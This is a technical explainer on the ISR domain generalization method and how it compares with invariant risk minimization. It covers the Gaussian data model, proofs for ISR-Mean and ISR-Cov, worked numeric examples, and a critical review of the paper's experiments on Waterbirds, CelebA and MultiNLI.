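# Invariant-feature subspace recovery: the domain generalization method of Wang, Si, Li and Zhao

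## What problem does the method address, and why does invariant risk minimization need so many environments?

Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) is a machine learning method for training a classifier on data from several sources so that it also predicts well on data from a source it has never seen. Researchers call this task domain generalization and call the sources environments. An environment can be a hospital, a camera, a country or anything else whose data may follow its own distribution. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* introduced ISR as a pair of short algorithms with proofs. Haoxiang Wang, Haozhe Si, Bo Li and Han Zhao of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Baltimore in July 2022.

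Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, minimizes the average loss over all the training data pooled together. A model trained this way can rely on a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but can't be expected to hold in the same way elsewhere. For example, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021). A model can therefore score well by learning to recognize water, but it will then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

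Pooling also discards the record of which environment each example came from, which can help a learner identify invariant features. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine cow pictures from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. The background predicts "cow" in both countries, but with different strength, while a cow's shape has the same relationship to the label in both. A learner that knows which country each picture came from can in principle tell the two kinds of feature apart. ISR and invariant risk minimization differ in how many environments they need to do this.

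### The Gaussian model and the predictor to aim for

Wang and colleagues take their data model from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Each example begins with a label y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Two hidden vectors then follow from the label:

z_c ∼ N(yμ_c, σ_c²I), with d_c coordinates

z_e ∼ N(yμ_e, σ_e²I), with d_s coordinates

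Here N(m, σ²I) is a Gaussian centered on m with variance σ² in every direction. The invariant features z_c, like the bird's beak and feet, have the same μ_c and σ_c in every environment. The spurious features z_e, like the background, have a mean and variance that depend on the environment e. For each training example, the learner gets the label, the environment and the mixture x = Az_c + Bz_e, but not z_c or z_e themselves. The combined matrix [A, B] is fixed and invertible.

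The theory assumes unlimited data from each environment, so the only limited quantity is E, the number of training environments. An algorithm's environment complexity is the number of training environments it needs to find the right predictor.

Which predictor is the right one? If z_c and z_e were visible, Bayes' rule would give the odds of y = +1 exactly. For two Gaussian clouds centered on μ and −μ, the log of the ratio of their densities at a point z is (|z + μ|² − |z − μ|²)/2σ², which simplifies to 2μ·z/σ². In environment e, then,

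log-odds = log(η/(1−η)) + (2μ_c/σ_c²)·z_c + (2μ_e/σ_e²)·z_e.

Only the last term changes with the environment. Dropping it leaves the optimal invariant predictor, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c² on the invariant features and bias log(η/(1−η)). In any environment where μ_e is not zero, this predictor is less accurate than the full formula because it discards information about the label. But its error rate is the same in every environment, whereas the error rate of a classifier that puts any weight on z_e approaches 100% in environments whose spurious mean points far enough against that weight.

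### What IRM minimizes

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) as a way to get there from data. It splits the predictor into a featurizer Φ, which turns x into features, and a classifier β on top. Writing R^e for the average loss in environment e, the problem is

minimize Σ_e R^e(Φ, β) over Φ and β, subject to: β minimizes R^e(Φ, ·) in every training environment e.

The constraint is meant to enforce invariance by requiring a single β to be optimal in every environment. Such a β exists for z_c but not for raw z_e, because the best weights on z_e are 2μ_e/σ_e², which differ between environments.

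As written, the problem has an optimization inside each constraint of another optimization. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself, fixes the classifier at the number w = 1, and replaces the constraint with a penalty of strength λ:

minimize Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ·(∂R^e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The penalty for an environment is zero when no small rescaling of the predictions would lower the loss there.

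Neither problem is convex, so an optimizer can settle in a solution that is only locally best. For example, let μ_c = σ_c = 1 and η = 1/2, and consider predictors of the form a·z_c. The constraint holds at a = 2, which is the best weight, and at a = 0, because rescaling a prediction of zero changes nothing. It fails at the midpoint, a = 1, because doubling that prediction would lower the loss. A convex set would have to contain the midpoint. Similarly, the IRMv1 penalty is zero at a = 0 and a = 2 but positive at a = 1. With a large λ, there is a second local minimum near a = 0, where the predicted probabilities stay close to 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the general picture for squared loss, in which each environment's constraint is an ellipsoid and the ellipsoids intersect in several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor.

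### Counting environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues put the optimization trouble aside and ask what IRM would deliver if someone could always find its global minimum. Their Theorem 5.1, for linear featurizers, has two halves:

- If E > d_s, and the environments meet mild non-degeneracy conditions, every featurizer that satisfies the constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features. The optimal invariant predictor is then the global minimum.
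- If E ≤ d_s, and the spurious means are linearly independent, some featurizer that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint, and its training risk is strictly lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor.

In the second case a perfect optimizer does not help, since the global minimum itself relies on spurious features.

The construction behind the second half explains the count. It uses a direction p of length 1 in the spurious space such that p·μ_e = cσ_e² in every training environment, with the same constant c. The single feature p·z_e then has mean y·cσ_e² and variance σ_e², so its best weight is 2cσ_e²/σ_e² = 2c, which is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one linear equation for p, and p has d_s coordinates, so the equations always have a solution when there are at most d_s environments and their means are linearly independent.

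Take the smallest interesting case: one invariant feature, two spurious ones (z_1 and z_2), μ_c = σ_c = 1, η = 1/2, and no mixing, so that x is just (z_c, z_1, z_2). Environment 1 has spurious mean (1, 0) and variance 1. Environment 2 has spurious mean (0, 1) and variance 2. With p = (1, 2)/√5:

- Environment 1: p·μ_1 = 1/√5, so the best weight is 2·(1/√5)/1 = 2/√5.
- Environment 2: p·μ_2 = 2/√5, so the best weight is 2·(2/√5)/2 = 2/√5.

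The weights are the same, so the feature satisfies the constraint. The resulting classifier predicts y from the sign of 2z_c + (2/√5)(p·z_e), or equivalently of the score s = z_c + 0.2z_1 + 0.4z_2. If a score is Gaussian with mean m (for y = +1) and variance v, its sign is correct with probability F(m/√v), where F is the standard normal distribution function.

- Environment 1: m = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and v = 1 + (0.04 + 0.16)·1 = 1.2, so the accuracy is F(1.095), about 86%.
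- Environment 2: m = 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and v = 1 + 0.2·2 = 1.4, so the accuracy is F(1.183), about 88%.
- A new environment with mean (−1, −1) and variance 1: m = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and v = 1.2, so the accuracy is F(0.365), about 64%.

The invariant predictor has m = v = 1 in every environment, and F(1) is about 84%. The table compares these values with those of the classifiers that are best within one environment.

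| Classifier predicts the sign of | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_c (optimal invariant predictor) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| z_c + 0.2z_1 + 0.4z_2 (satisfies IRM's constraint) | 86% | 88% | 64% |
| z_c + z_1 (best in environment 1) | 92% | 72% | 50% |
| z_c + 0.5z_2 (best in environment 2) | 81% | 89% | 67% |

IRM rules out the predictors in the last two rows, which are each tuned to one environment, but it cannot rule out the one in the second row. Another feasible predictor may have an even lower training risk, but whichever has the lowest must use spurious features, because the invariant predictor has a higher training risk than the one in the second row.

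A feasible predictor can also ignore z_c and rely entirely on the shortcut. Rosenfeld and colleagues show (Theorem 5.3) that one such predictor has a lower error rate than the invariant one when the spurious signal is strong enough. In the example, the accuracy of p·z_e alone is only 67% and 74%. Tripling the two spurious means raises it to 91% and 97%, still with matching weights.

IRM can still fail with exactly d_s + 1 environments, although that meets the threshold E > d_s. One of the non-degeneracy conditions requires a certain ratio, built from the means and variances, to differ between at least two environments. With d_s + 1 environments it never does. If no mean is an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum with weights adding to 1), some fixed q and k satisfy σ_e² = q·μ_e + k in every environment, and the ratio always equals k. If the example gains a third environment, with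 mean (1, 1) and variance 4, the single feature 2.14z_c + 0.31z_1 + 0.46z_2 has means of 2.45, 2.61 and 2.91 in the three environments. Its variances are twice those values, up to rounding, so its best weight is 1 in all three. It therefore satisfies the constraint, and it is right 87%, 87% and 89% of the time. The proof rules out such failures only from d_s + 2 environments onwards. The requirement is still linear in d_s, but Wang and colleagues give it as d_s + 1 when they compare IRM with ISR.

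Linear growth was already an improvement on the earlier theory. The original guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues requires about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the dimension of x and r is the rank of the featurizer. In the example, this formula gives five for a featurizer that keeps only z_c.

A small simulation by Rosenfeld and colleagues agrees with their theorem. They drew data from the model with three invariant and six spurious features, and trained IRM five times with different spurious means. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM and failed catastrophically when they reversed the spurious correlations at test time. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, as it occasionally did with exactly six. They had to search for a penalty strength and learning rate that kept training from collapsing to the ERM solution, so the optimization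 difficulty arises even on clean simulated data.

### Nonlinear featurizers, and what happens in practice

With a nonlinear featurizer, counting equations no longer works. In Theorem 6.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well wherever the training data lie and badly elsewhere. They place a ball around each training environment's spurious mean, and around its mirror image for the other label, making the balls large enough to hold nearly all the data. The featurizer outputs only z_c inside the balls and all the features outside them, and the classifier on top is the one ERM would choose.

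In high dimensions, almost no training point falls outside the balls. The bound on the fraction outside shrinks exponentially in d_s and is below four in a million for 100 spurious features and moderately sized balls, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. But a new environment whose spurious mean is far from all the training means has nearly all its data outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as ERM. If that environment also reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than about 97% of examples. A near-zero penalty is therefore no evidence of invariance away from the training data, although the result shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it.

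IRMv1 also has a weakness because it checks only whether rescaling helps. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found this weakness in a problem with two binary inputs, described in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* One input agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, and the other agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. When they flipped the second input's correlation at test time, full IRM had a squared loss of 0.18, and ERM, which ignores invariance, had 0.28. The version of IRM restricted to linear classifiers, which IRMv1 approximates, had 0.38, worse than ERM. They prove that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments.

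In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, a coauthor of the original IRM paper, now concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They planted shortcuts in three text datasets in three different ways, trained on two environments, and reversed the shortcut at test time. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data that resembled the training set. This probably does not contradict the linear theory, because each setting contains one deliberate shortcut, which comes close to d_s = 1, and two environments exceed that.

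Nobody knows d_s for photographs of birds, and it is unlikely to be 1. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. For environments that differ in their spurious means, they measure this variety with a matrix that adds up the differences between every pair of means, and their guarantee requires this matrix to show some variation in every spurious direction. The means of E environments differ along at most E − 1 independent directions, so a method that uses only the means needs at least d_s + 1 environments, however well they are chosen.

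## How do ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov find the invariant features, and why do the proofs work?

ISR first finds the directions in which the spurious features move the input x, using each environment's class means (ISR-Mean) or class covariances (ISR-Cov). It then removes those directions and fits an ordinary linear classifier to what is left. IRM, by contrast, searches for the features and the classifier together.

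### ISR-Mean

Wang and colleagues give the algorithm in four steps:

1. In each training environment, average the inputs of all examples with label +1. Call the result x̄_e.
2. Stack the E averages as the rows of a matrix and apply principal component analysis to it.
3. Keep the d_c directions with the smallest eigenvalues, as the rows of a matrix P.
4. Replace every training input x with Px, pool the environments, and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

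Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from a set of points and then finds perpendicular directions along which the centered points vary. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which is the variance of the points along it. ISR-Mean applies PCA to the E class averages rather than to individual examples, so a large eigenvalue marks a direction along which the averages differ greatly between environments. ISR-Mean discards these directions, whereas most uses of PCA keep them. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction along which all the averages have the same coordinate.

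The averages have to come from a single class because the two classes have opposite means in the Gaussian model. With balanced labels, the average over both classes is therefore zero in every environment. Class −1 would work as well as class +1, but using both would add no information, because the averages for one are the negatives of the averages for the other.

With unlimited data, the average for environment e is exactly

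x̄_e = Aμ_c + Bμ_e.

Write μ̄ for the average of the spurious means over the training environments. Subtracting the average of all the x̄_e then leaves

x̄_e − (Aμ_c + Bμ̄) = B(μ_e − μ̄).

The invariant part has canceled, since it is the same in every environment. Now take a direction p with eigenvalue zero. The centered averages have no variance along p, so pᵀB(μ_e − μ̄) = 0 for every e. If the vectors μ_e − μ̄ span the whole d_s-dimensional spurious space, the only vector perpendicular to all of them is zero, and therefore pᵀB = 0. For any single example,

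pᵀx = pᵀAz_c + pᵀBz_e = pᵀAz_c.

This last line is the key step in the proof. It shows that pᵀx contains no part of z_e in any example, not even its noise, although the algorithm uses only averages. This holds because x is a linear function of the hidden features, with the same A and B in every environment. For the same reason, pᵀx contains no part of z_e in environments outside the training data.

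The condition pᵀB = 0 amounts to d_s independent equations in the d coordinates of p, so the solutions form a space of dimension d − d_s = d_c. By Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper, if E > d_s, then exactly d_c eigenvalues are zero, the others are positive, and the classifier from step 4 is the optimal invariant predictor.

### Mixed features that are not perpendicular

The algorithm projects x onto the directions perpendicular to the columns of B. These can differ from the columns of A, which are the directions in which the invariant features move the input.

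Suppose there is one invariant feature z_c and one spurious feature z_e, with A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 1). Then x = (z_c + z_e, z_e). Projecting onto A would give x₁ = z_c + z_e, which still contains the spurious feature. If μ_c = 1 and two environments have spurious means 1 and 3, the class averages are (2, 1) and (4, 3). They differ along (1, 1), so the direction with eigenvalue zero is (1, −1), up to scaling. Projecting onto this direction gives x₁ − x₂ = z_c, the invariant feature. The proof requires the matrix [A, B] to be invertible, but A and B need not be perpendicular.

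### Why ordinary training is safe afterwards

Step 4 uses ERM on pooled data. This procedure fails on the original inputs, but after the projection the learner's input is Px = Kz_c, where K = PA is a d_c × d_c matrix.

K is invertible, because otherwise some nonzero combination p of the rows of P would satisfy pᵀA = 0. Every combination of those rows also satisfies pᵀB = 0, so p would contradict the invertibility of [A, B]. The projection therefore preserves all the information in z_c. Because z_c has the same relationship to the label in every environment, pooling the projected data combines identical distributions, and ERM has no environment-specific pattern to fit.

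A lemma from Rosenfeld and colleagues supplies the weights. If the features have class means m and −m and covariance S, the best weights for the logistic loss (the standard loss for fitting class probabilities) are 2S⁻¹m. Here m = Kμ_c and S = σ_c²KKᵀ, so the weights are w = 2(Kᵀ)⁻¹μ_c/σ_c², and

w·Px = (2μ_c/σ_c²)·z_c.

The fitted classifier does not depend on K, so it is the same whichever basis PCA returns for the zero-eigenvalue directions. With the bias log(η/(1−η)), it is the optimal invariant predictor.

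### The example with two and with three environments

The example from the previous section has x = (z_c, z_1, z_2), with spurious means (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the two training environments. The class averages are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Centering them gives (0, ½, −½) and (0, −½, ½), which lie on one line. PCA finds eigenvalues of ½, 0 and 0.

There are two zero eigenvalues but only one invariant feature. Like z_c, the sum z_1 + z_2 has the same class mean in both environments, so the means alone are not enough to identify it as spurious. In the spurious space, ISR-Mean can safely remove only the direction (1, −1), and (1, 1) remains.

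ERM can therefore still use z_1 + z_2. It learns approximately the sign of z_c + (z_1 + z_2)/3, which is right 89% and 87% of the time in the two training environments, but only 62% in the new environment with mean (−1, −1) and variance 1. ERM on all three original features also scores 62%. It gives almost the same classifier because it already weights z_1 and z_2 nearly equally, so removing their difference changes little. The shortcut that satisfied IRM's constraint scored 64%, so with two environments ISR-Mean has no advantage in this example.

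Now let the learner train on the environment with mean (−1, −1) as well. The class averages are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, −1), and their average is (1, 0, 0). The centered spurious parts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), whose covariance matrix is

(1/3) × [2 1; 1 2],

with a semicolon separating the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1/3, along (1, −1), and 1, along (1, 1). Together with the zero for z_c, the three eigenvalues are 0, 1/3 and 1. Only z_c survives, and the classifier is right 84% of the time in every environment.

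The centering step is essential because the three uncentered averages are linearly independent, so without it no eigenvalue would be zero. Wang and colleagues state in their appendix that the uncentered matrix has rank d_s when E > d_s. Here d_s is 2, but the matrix has rank 3. This slip doesn't affect the result, because the rest of the proof uses the centered matrix and gives its rank correctly.

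### Partial recovery with too few environments

The means of E environments differ along at most E − 1 directions, so PCA finds at most E − 1 positive eigenvalues. When E ≤ d_s, more than d_c eigenvalues are zero, and step 3 becomes ambiguous. If we request one direction in the two-environment example, PCA software could return z_c, the purely spurious z_1 + z_2, or any mixture of them.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) revises this step by taking the d_s directions with the largest eigenvalues and keeping everything perpendicular to them. This gives the same answer when there are enough environments, but it is still ambiguous when there are too few, because some of the top d_s eigenvalues are then zero. The appendix gives a better rule, which removes only the directions with positive eigenvalues. It never discards invariant information, but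 it keeps every spurious direction that can't be detected from the means.

According to the same appendix, the directions with positive eigenvalues pick out only spurious features. This is true if the columns of A and B are perpendicular, but not in general. In the example with A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 1), the direction with the positive eigenvalue is (1, 1), and projecting onto it gives x₁ + x₂ = z_c + 2z_e, which contains both features. The algorithm does not rely on the claim, since it discards that direction and recovers z_c from x₁ − x₂.

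The main assumption about the means has a related problem. Wang and colleagues require that no spurious mean be an affine combination of the others. In d_s dimensions, at most d_s + 1 points can satisfy this. For example, if three points in a plane form a triangle, every other point in the plane is an affine combination of them. Taken literally, the assumption cannot hold when E > d_s + 1, although Theorem 1 covers every E > d_s. The natural fix is to require it only of some set of d_s + 1 means. The differences between those means then span the spurious space, which is all the proof uses, and this remains true when more environments are added.

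Extra environments help check whether all the spurious directions have been found. If there are E − 1 positive eigenvalues, the maximum, another environment might reveal one more spurious direction. Fewer positive eigenvalues suggest that the search is complete, unless the environments are redundant. In the example, a fourth environment would still give only two positive eigenvalues, although three would be possible.

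### ISR-Cov

An average is a single vector, so each new environment can reveal at most one new direction. A covariance matrix describes the spread of the data in all directions, and ISR-Cov uses this to manage with two environments. It replaces the first three steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the inputs with label +1 in each environment. Pick two environments whose matrices differ, and subtract one matrix from the other.
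2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the difference.
3. Keep the d_c eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are smallest in absolute value.

The last step, pooled ERM on the projected data, is the same as before. The absolute value in step 3 matters because a difference of covariance matrices can have negative eigenvalues.

Under the model, the covariance matrix of one class in environment e is

Σ_e = σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ.

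Subtracting cancels the invariant term:

Σ_1 − Σ_2 = (σ_1² − σ_2²)BBᵀ.

If σ_1 ≠ σ_2, a direction p with eigenvalue zero satisfies BBᵀp = 0. Multiplying by pᵀ gives |Bᵀp|² = 0, so pᵀB = 0. ISR-Mean derives the same condition from the means, and the rest of the proof is the same. By Theorem 2, two environments with different spurious variances are enough, whatever d_s is. No algorithm could work with only one, because nothing in a single environment distinguishes invariant features from spurious ones.

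In the example, the spurious variances are 1 and 2, so the two class covariances are diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). Their difference is diagonal with entries (0, −1, −1), which are its eigenvalues. The only zero eigenvalue corresponds to z_c, so ISR-Cov recovers the invariant feature from the same two environments where ISR-Mean failed.

Here too, the method would fail if the classes were mixed. The covariance of all the data contains an extra term for the distance between the two classes, and that term combines invariant and spurious means. If the labels in the example are balanced, the difference of the two full covariance matrices has no zero eigenvalue.

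ISR-Cov places no condition on the spurious means, which could even be identical in the two environments. It requires a change in the variance of the spurious features. Under the model, all spurious features in an environment share the variance σ_e², so when it changes, it changes in all d_s directions at once.

### Averaging over pairs of environments

With finite data, the eigenvalues that should be zero are only close to it. If σ_1 and σ_2 are also close to each other, the nonzero eigenvalues are small too, and sampling noise can make the two groups hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues therefore use a more robust version of ISR-Cov in their experiments. It repeats the first three steps for many pairs of environments and then averages the resulting subspaces. E environments give up to E(E − 1)/2 pairs, so ten give up to 45.

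The robust version combines the estimated subspaces using the flag mean. It turns each subspace into the matrix that projects onto it, adds up these matrices, and keeps the d_c eigenvectors of the sum with the largest eigenvalues. These directions lie closest, overall, to all the estimated subspaces. For example, if noise tilts one estimate of z_c to (1, 0.1, 0) and another to (1, −0.1, 0), the flag mean is (1, 0, 0). Averaging the eigenvectors themselves would not work, because p and −p describe the same direction and could cancel.

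With unlimited data, every usable pair gives the same subspace, so the theorem does not need the averaging. Averaging plausibly helps with finite data, but the paper gives no bound on the benefit. The 45 estimates come from the same ten environments, so their errors are not independent. With two environments, there is only one pair, so no averaging takes place.

### How the theory compares with IRM

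ISR-Mean does not improve on IRM's environment count, as Wang and colleagues note in their conference slides. Only ISR-Cov breaks the dependence on d_s.

| | IRM | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments needed | d_s + 1 | d_s + 1 | 2 |
| Condition on spurious means | Some d_s + 1 affinely independent | Some d_s + 1 affinely independent | None |
| Condition on spurious variances | A ratio of means and variances must differ between environments | None | Must differ between at least two environments |
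| Optimization | Non-convex | Eigenvectors, then a convex fit | Eigenvectors, then a convex fit |
| Computation | A training run for each penalty strength tried | One eigendecomposition and one linear fit | The same, or one eigendecomposition per pair in the robust version |

Wang, Si, Li and Zhao count it as an advantage that ISR-Mean doesn't need the variance condition in IRM's proof. The advantage is real but small, because that condition is stricter than IRM needs. If all environments have the same spurious variance, the ratio is constant and the condition fails. Yet IRM's constraint then forces the spurious part of the predictor to have the same mean in every environment, and with enough environments only a spurious weight of zero achieves this. IRM can fail when the variances are unequal and happen to line up with the means, as in the three-environment example of the previous section.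 ISR-Mean would succeed there, because the three means form a triangle and the method doesn't use the variances.

The difference in optimization matters more. IRM's guarantee applies to a global minimum that an optimizer may never reach, whereas standard software reliably solves each step of ISR. Fitting a linear classifier with the logistic loss is a convex problem. Finding eigenvectors is nonconvex, but standard algorithms still reach the global solution. ISR also requires only modestly more computation than ERM. For an input with 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about four million entries, and an ordinary computer can decompose it.

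But ISR, unlike IRM, needs the dimension d_c (or equivalently d_s). The learner can find it by counting zero eigenvalues if it has unlimited data and enough environments, but with real data someone has to choose it.

The gap between needing two environments and needing d_s + 1 does not depend on the Gaussian model's equal variances. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) study a version in which the spurious features have a full covariance matrix in each environment, made up of an arbitrary part and a random part. They prove that with E ≤ d_s and linearly independent means, IRM's constraint still admits a predictor that uses only spurious features. An appendix gives an algorithm very close to ISR-Cov. It subtracts one environment's class covariance from another's and projects out the directions that remain. This works because the difference of two such random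 matrices is almost surely invertible, so the subtraction again exposes every column of B. They then compute the final weights directly from the projected mean and covariance instead of running ERM.

The two groups arrived at the idea at about the same time. Wang and colleagues note that the other group's algorithm first appeared in a November 2021 revision, as they were finishing their own paper. They call its assumptions stricter than theirs, but that is debatable. The random part excludes the simple model with one variance per environment, but the other group's model allows covariances of any shape, which the simple model does not.

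Chen and colleagues presented covariance subtraction as a secondary result. They preferred a method that matches feature covariances across successive small groups of environments, removing some spurious dimensions each time. The number of environments this method needs grows with the logarithm of d_s, while covariance subtraction needs only two, but they argue that matching carries over to general models and realistic data. They describe the two-environment algorithm as "extremely brittle and reliant on the data model".

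## What did the experiments show, and do the guarantees explain the results?

Wang and colleagues tested ISR on simulated data that mostly fit the theory's assumptions and on three real datasets that do not. On the simulated data, the number of environments each algorithm needed agreed with the theorems. On the real data, ISR usually raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious attribute where the model does worst. The theorems explain much less of this improvement.

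### Simulated data

The simulated problems come from the Linear Unit-Tests, published in 2021 by Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, who included three of the original IRM authors. Wang and colleagues used the classification problems with five invariant and five spurious features, two to ten training environments, and 10,000 examples per environment. They compared ISR with ERM, IRMv1, IGA (a variant of IRM), and an "oracle" (the optimal invariant predictor), and averaged the errors over 50 random seeds. In the test environments they shuffled the spurious features among the examples, which breaks their link with the label but does not reverse it.

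Example 3 follows the Gaussian model. Every coordinate of the invariant mean is 0.1, each coordinate of the spurious means is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 throughout. The spurious signal is therefore typically about ten times as strong as the invariant one. ISR-Mean matched the oracle once there were six environments, which is d_s + 1. IRMv1 and the other methods needed more environments. With equal spurious variances, IRM's constraint should also exclude the spurious features once there are six environments, so IRMv1 probably needs more because of its penalty or its optimizer.

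Equal variances also make Example 3 unsuitable for testing ISR-Cov, which needs them to differ. Wang and colleagues therefore made a variant, Example 3′, drawing each environment's spurious standard deviation from between 0.1 and 0.3. On Example 3′, ISR-Cov matched the oracle with only two environments, while the other methods did about as well as on Example 3.

In Example 2, the invariant features stand for cows and camels and the spurious ones for grass and sand. The background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in the first three environments. Both ISR algorithms performed as well as the oracle with few environments, although the theorem for ISR-Mean requires six. This is probably because all five spurious features switch sign together. Their class averages are 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 times the same vector, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so only one spurious direction changes between environments.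 The other four directions contain noise unrelated to the label, so keeping them does not hurt the classifier.

Each problem also has a scrambled version (2s, 3s and 3s′), in which a random orthonormal matrix mixes the features. ISR did equally well on these. But an orthonormal matrix keeps the invariant and spurious directions perpendicular, so the tests leave out the harder case of oblique directions, which the proofs also cover. The tests also come close to the theory's ideal of unlimited data, with 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, and d_c is known.

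### Three real datasets

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. CelebA has about 162,000 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the spurious attribute, since only 1,387 of the training images show blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are more common in the contradictions. Wang and colleagues give MultiNLI's training size as 20,000, which is probably a mistake, since the group sizes in Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, add up to about 206,000.

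In these experiments, each value of the spurious attribute counts as an environment. Waterbirds therefore has two environments, water and land, and both also appear in the test set. The experiment measures how well a model performs when the mix of birds and backgrounds changes, not how well it performs in an unseen environment. Kirichenko and colleagues draw the same distinction between such benchmarks and domain generalization.

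The Gaussian model doesn't fit this setup closely either. In the model, the spurious mean changes sign with the label, and the share of positive labels is the same in every environment. On Waterbirds, both kinds of bird in an environment have the same type of background, and the share of waterbirds changes from under 2% on land to about 85% on water. ISR can still isolate the background because it compares examples of a single class across environments. But no single bias term is optimal in both environments, so the theorem's optimal invariant predictor does not exist here in its original form.

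Wang and colleagues first trained neural networks, a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, with ERM, reweighting and GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization). Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, keeps adjusting the weights during training so that the groups with the highest loss count most. Reweighting and GroupDRO both need a group label for every training example.

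They stopped each run at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even the ERM networks benefited from some group labels. They then fitted ISR to the features from the network's hidden layers and replaced the last layer with the resulting classifier. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten seeds.

| Dataset | Network trained by | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
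|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 84.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 64.7 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

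The gains are largest for the ERM networks, where ISR-Cov adds 20 points on Waterbirds, 33 on CelebA and 8 on MultiNLI. The gains for the GroupDRO networks are small, and only those on CelebA, of two to three points, are larger than the spread between seeds. GroupDRO alone beats ERM followed by ISR on every dataset, by four to eight points. ISR's practical advantage is that it works on an already trained network.

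The paper's summary is slightly more favorable than its table. Wang and colleagues write that ISR-Mean can "consistently" raise the worst-case accuracy of trained models, but it lowers GroupDRO's score on Waterbirds from 90.8% to 90.4%. That drop is within the noise, and ISR-Cov improves the score in all nine rows. They also say that average accuracy stays around the same level. This is true in most rows, but ISR-Cov reduces the average accuracy of the CelebA ERM network from 95.1% to 90.1%. Many users would accept that five-point loss in exchange for a 33-point gain on the worst group.

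### Fewer environment labels, and a different network

ISR uses environment labels only to find the spurious directions, so it can work with fewer labels. Wang and colleagues tested this on the ERM networks for Waterbirds by hiding a random share of the labels. With 10% of the labels, ISR-Mean still reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 62.9% for the original networks. With 50%, ISR-Cov reached 80.9%. This is probably the paper's most useful practical result, since background labels are expensive and a random tenth covers only about six of the 56 waterbirds on land.

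They also tried ISR on CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions. They kept its features fixed and fitted only a linear classifier, a procedure called linear probing. On Waterbirds, an ordinary linear probe had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised this to 71.8% and ISR-Cov to only 55.8%, whereas ISR-Cov had done better than ISR-Mean on the ResNet-50. With reweighting, the linear probe scored 82.5% without ISR, 85.1% with ISR-Mean and 83.3% with ISR-Cov. So if all the group labels are available, reweighting improves the probe more than ISR-Mean alone does, and adding ISR-Mean improves it a little further.

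### How the code departs from the theorems

Each real dataset has only two environments, and principal component analysis of two points finds the line through them. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean therefore subtracts the average feature vector of one kind of bird on land from the average for the same kind on water, and treats the difference as the spurious direction. The theorem covers this case only if d_s = 1, and Wang and colleagues assume this in their appendix. Nobody has shown that it is true of a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features. Two forests can differ in many ways, and the direction from the average land scene to the average water scene captures only one of them.

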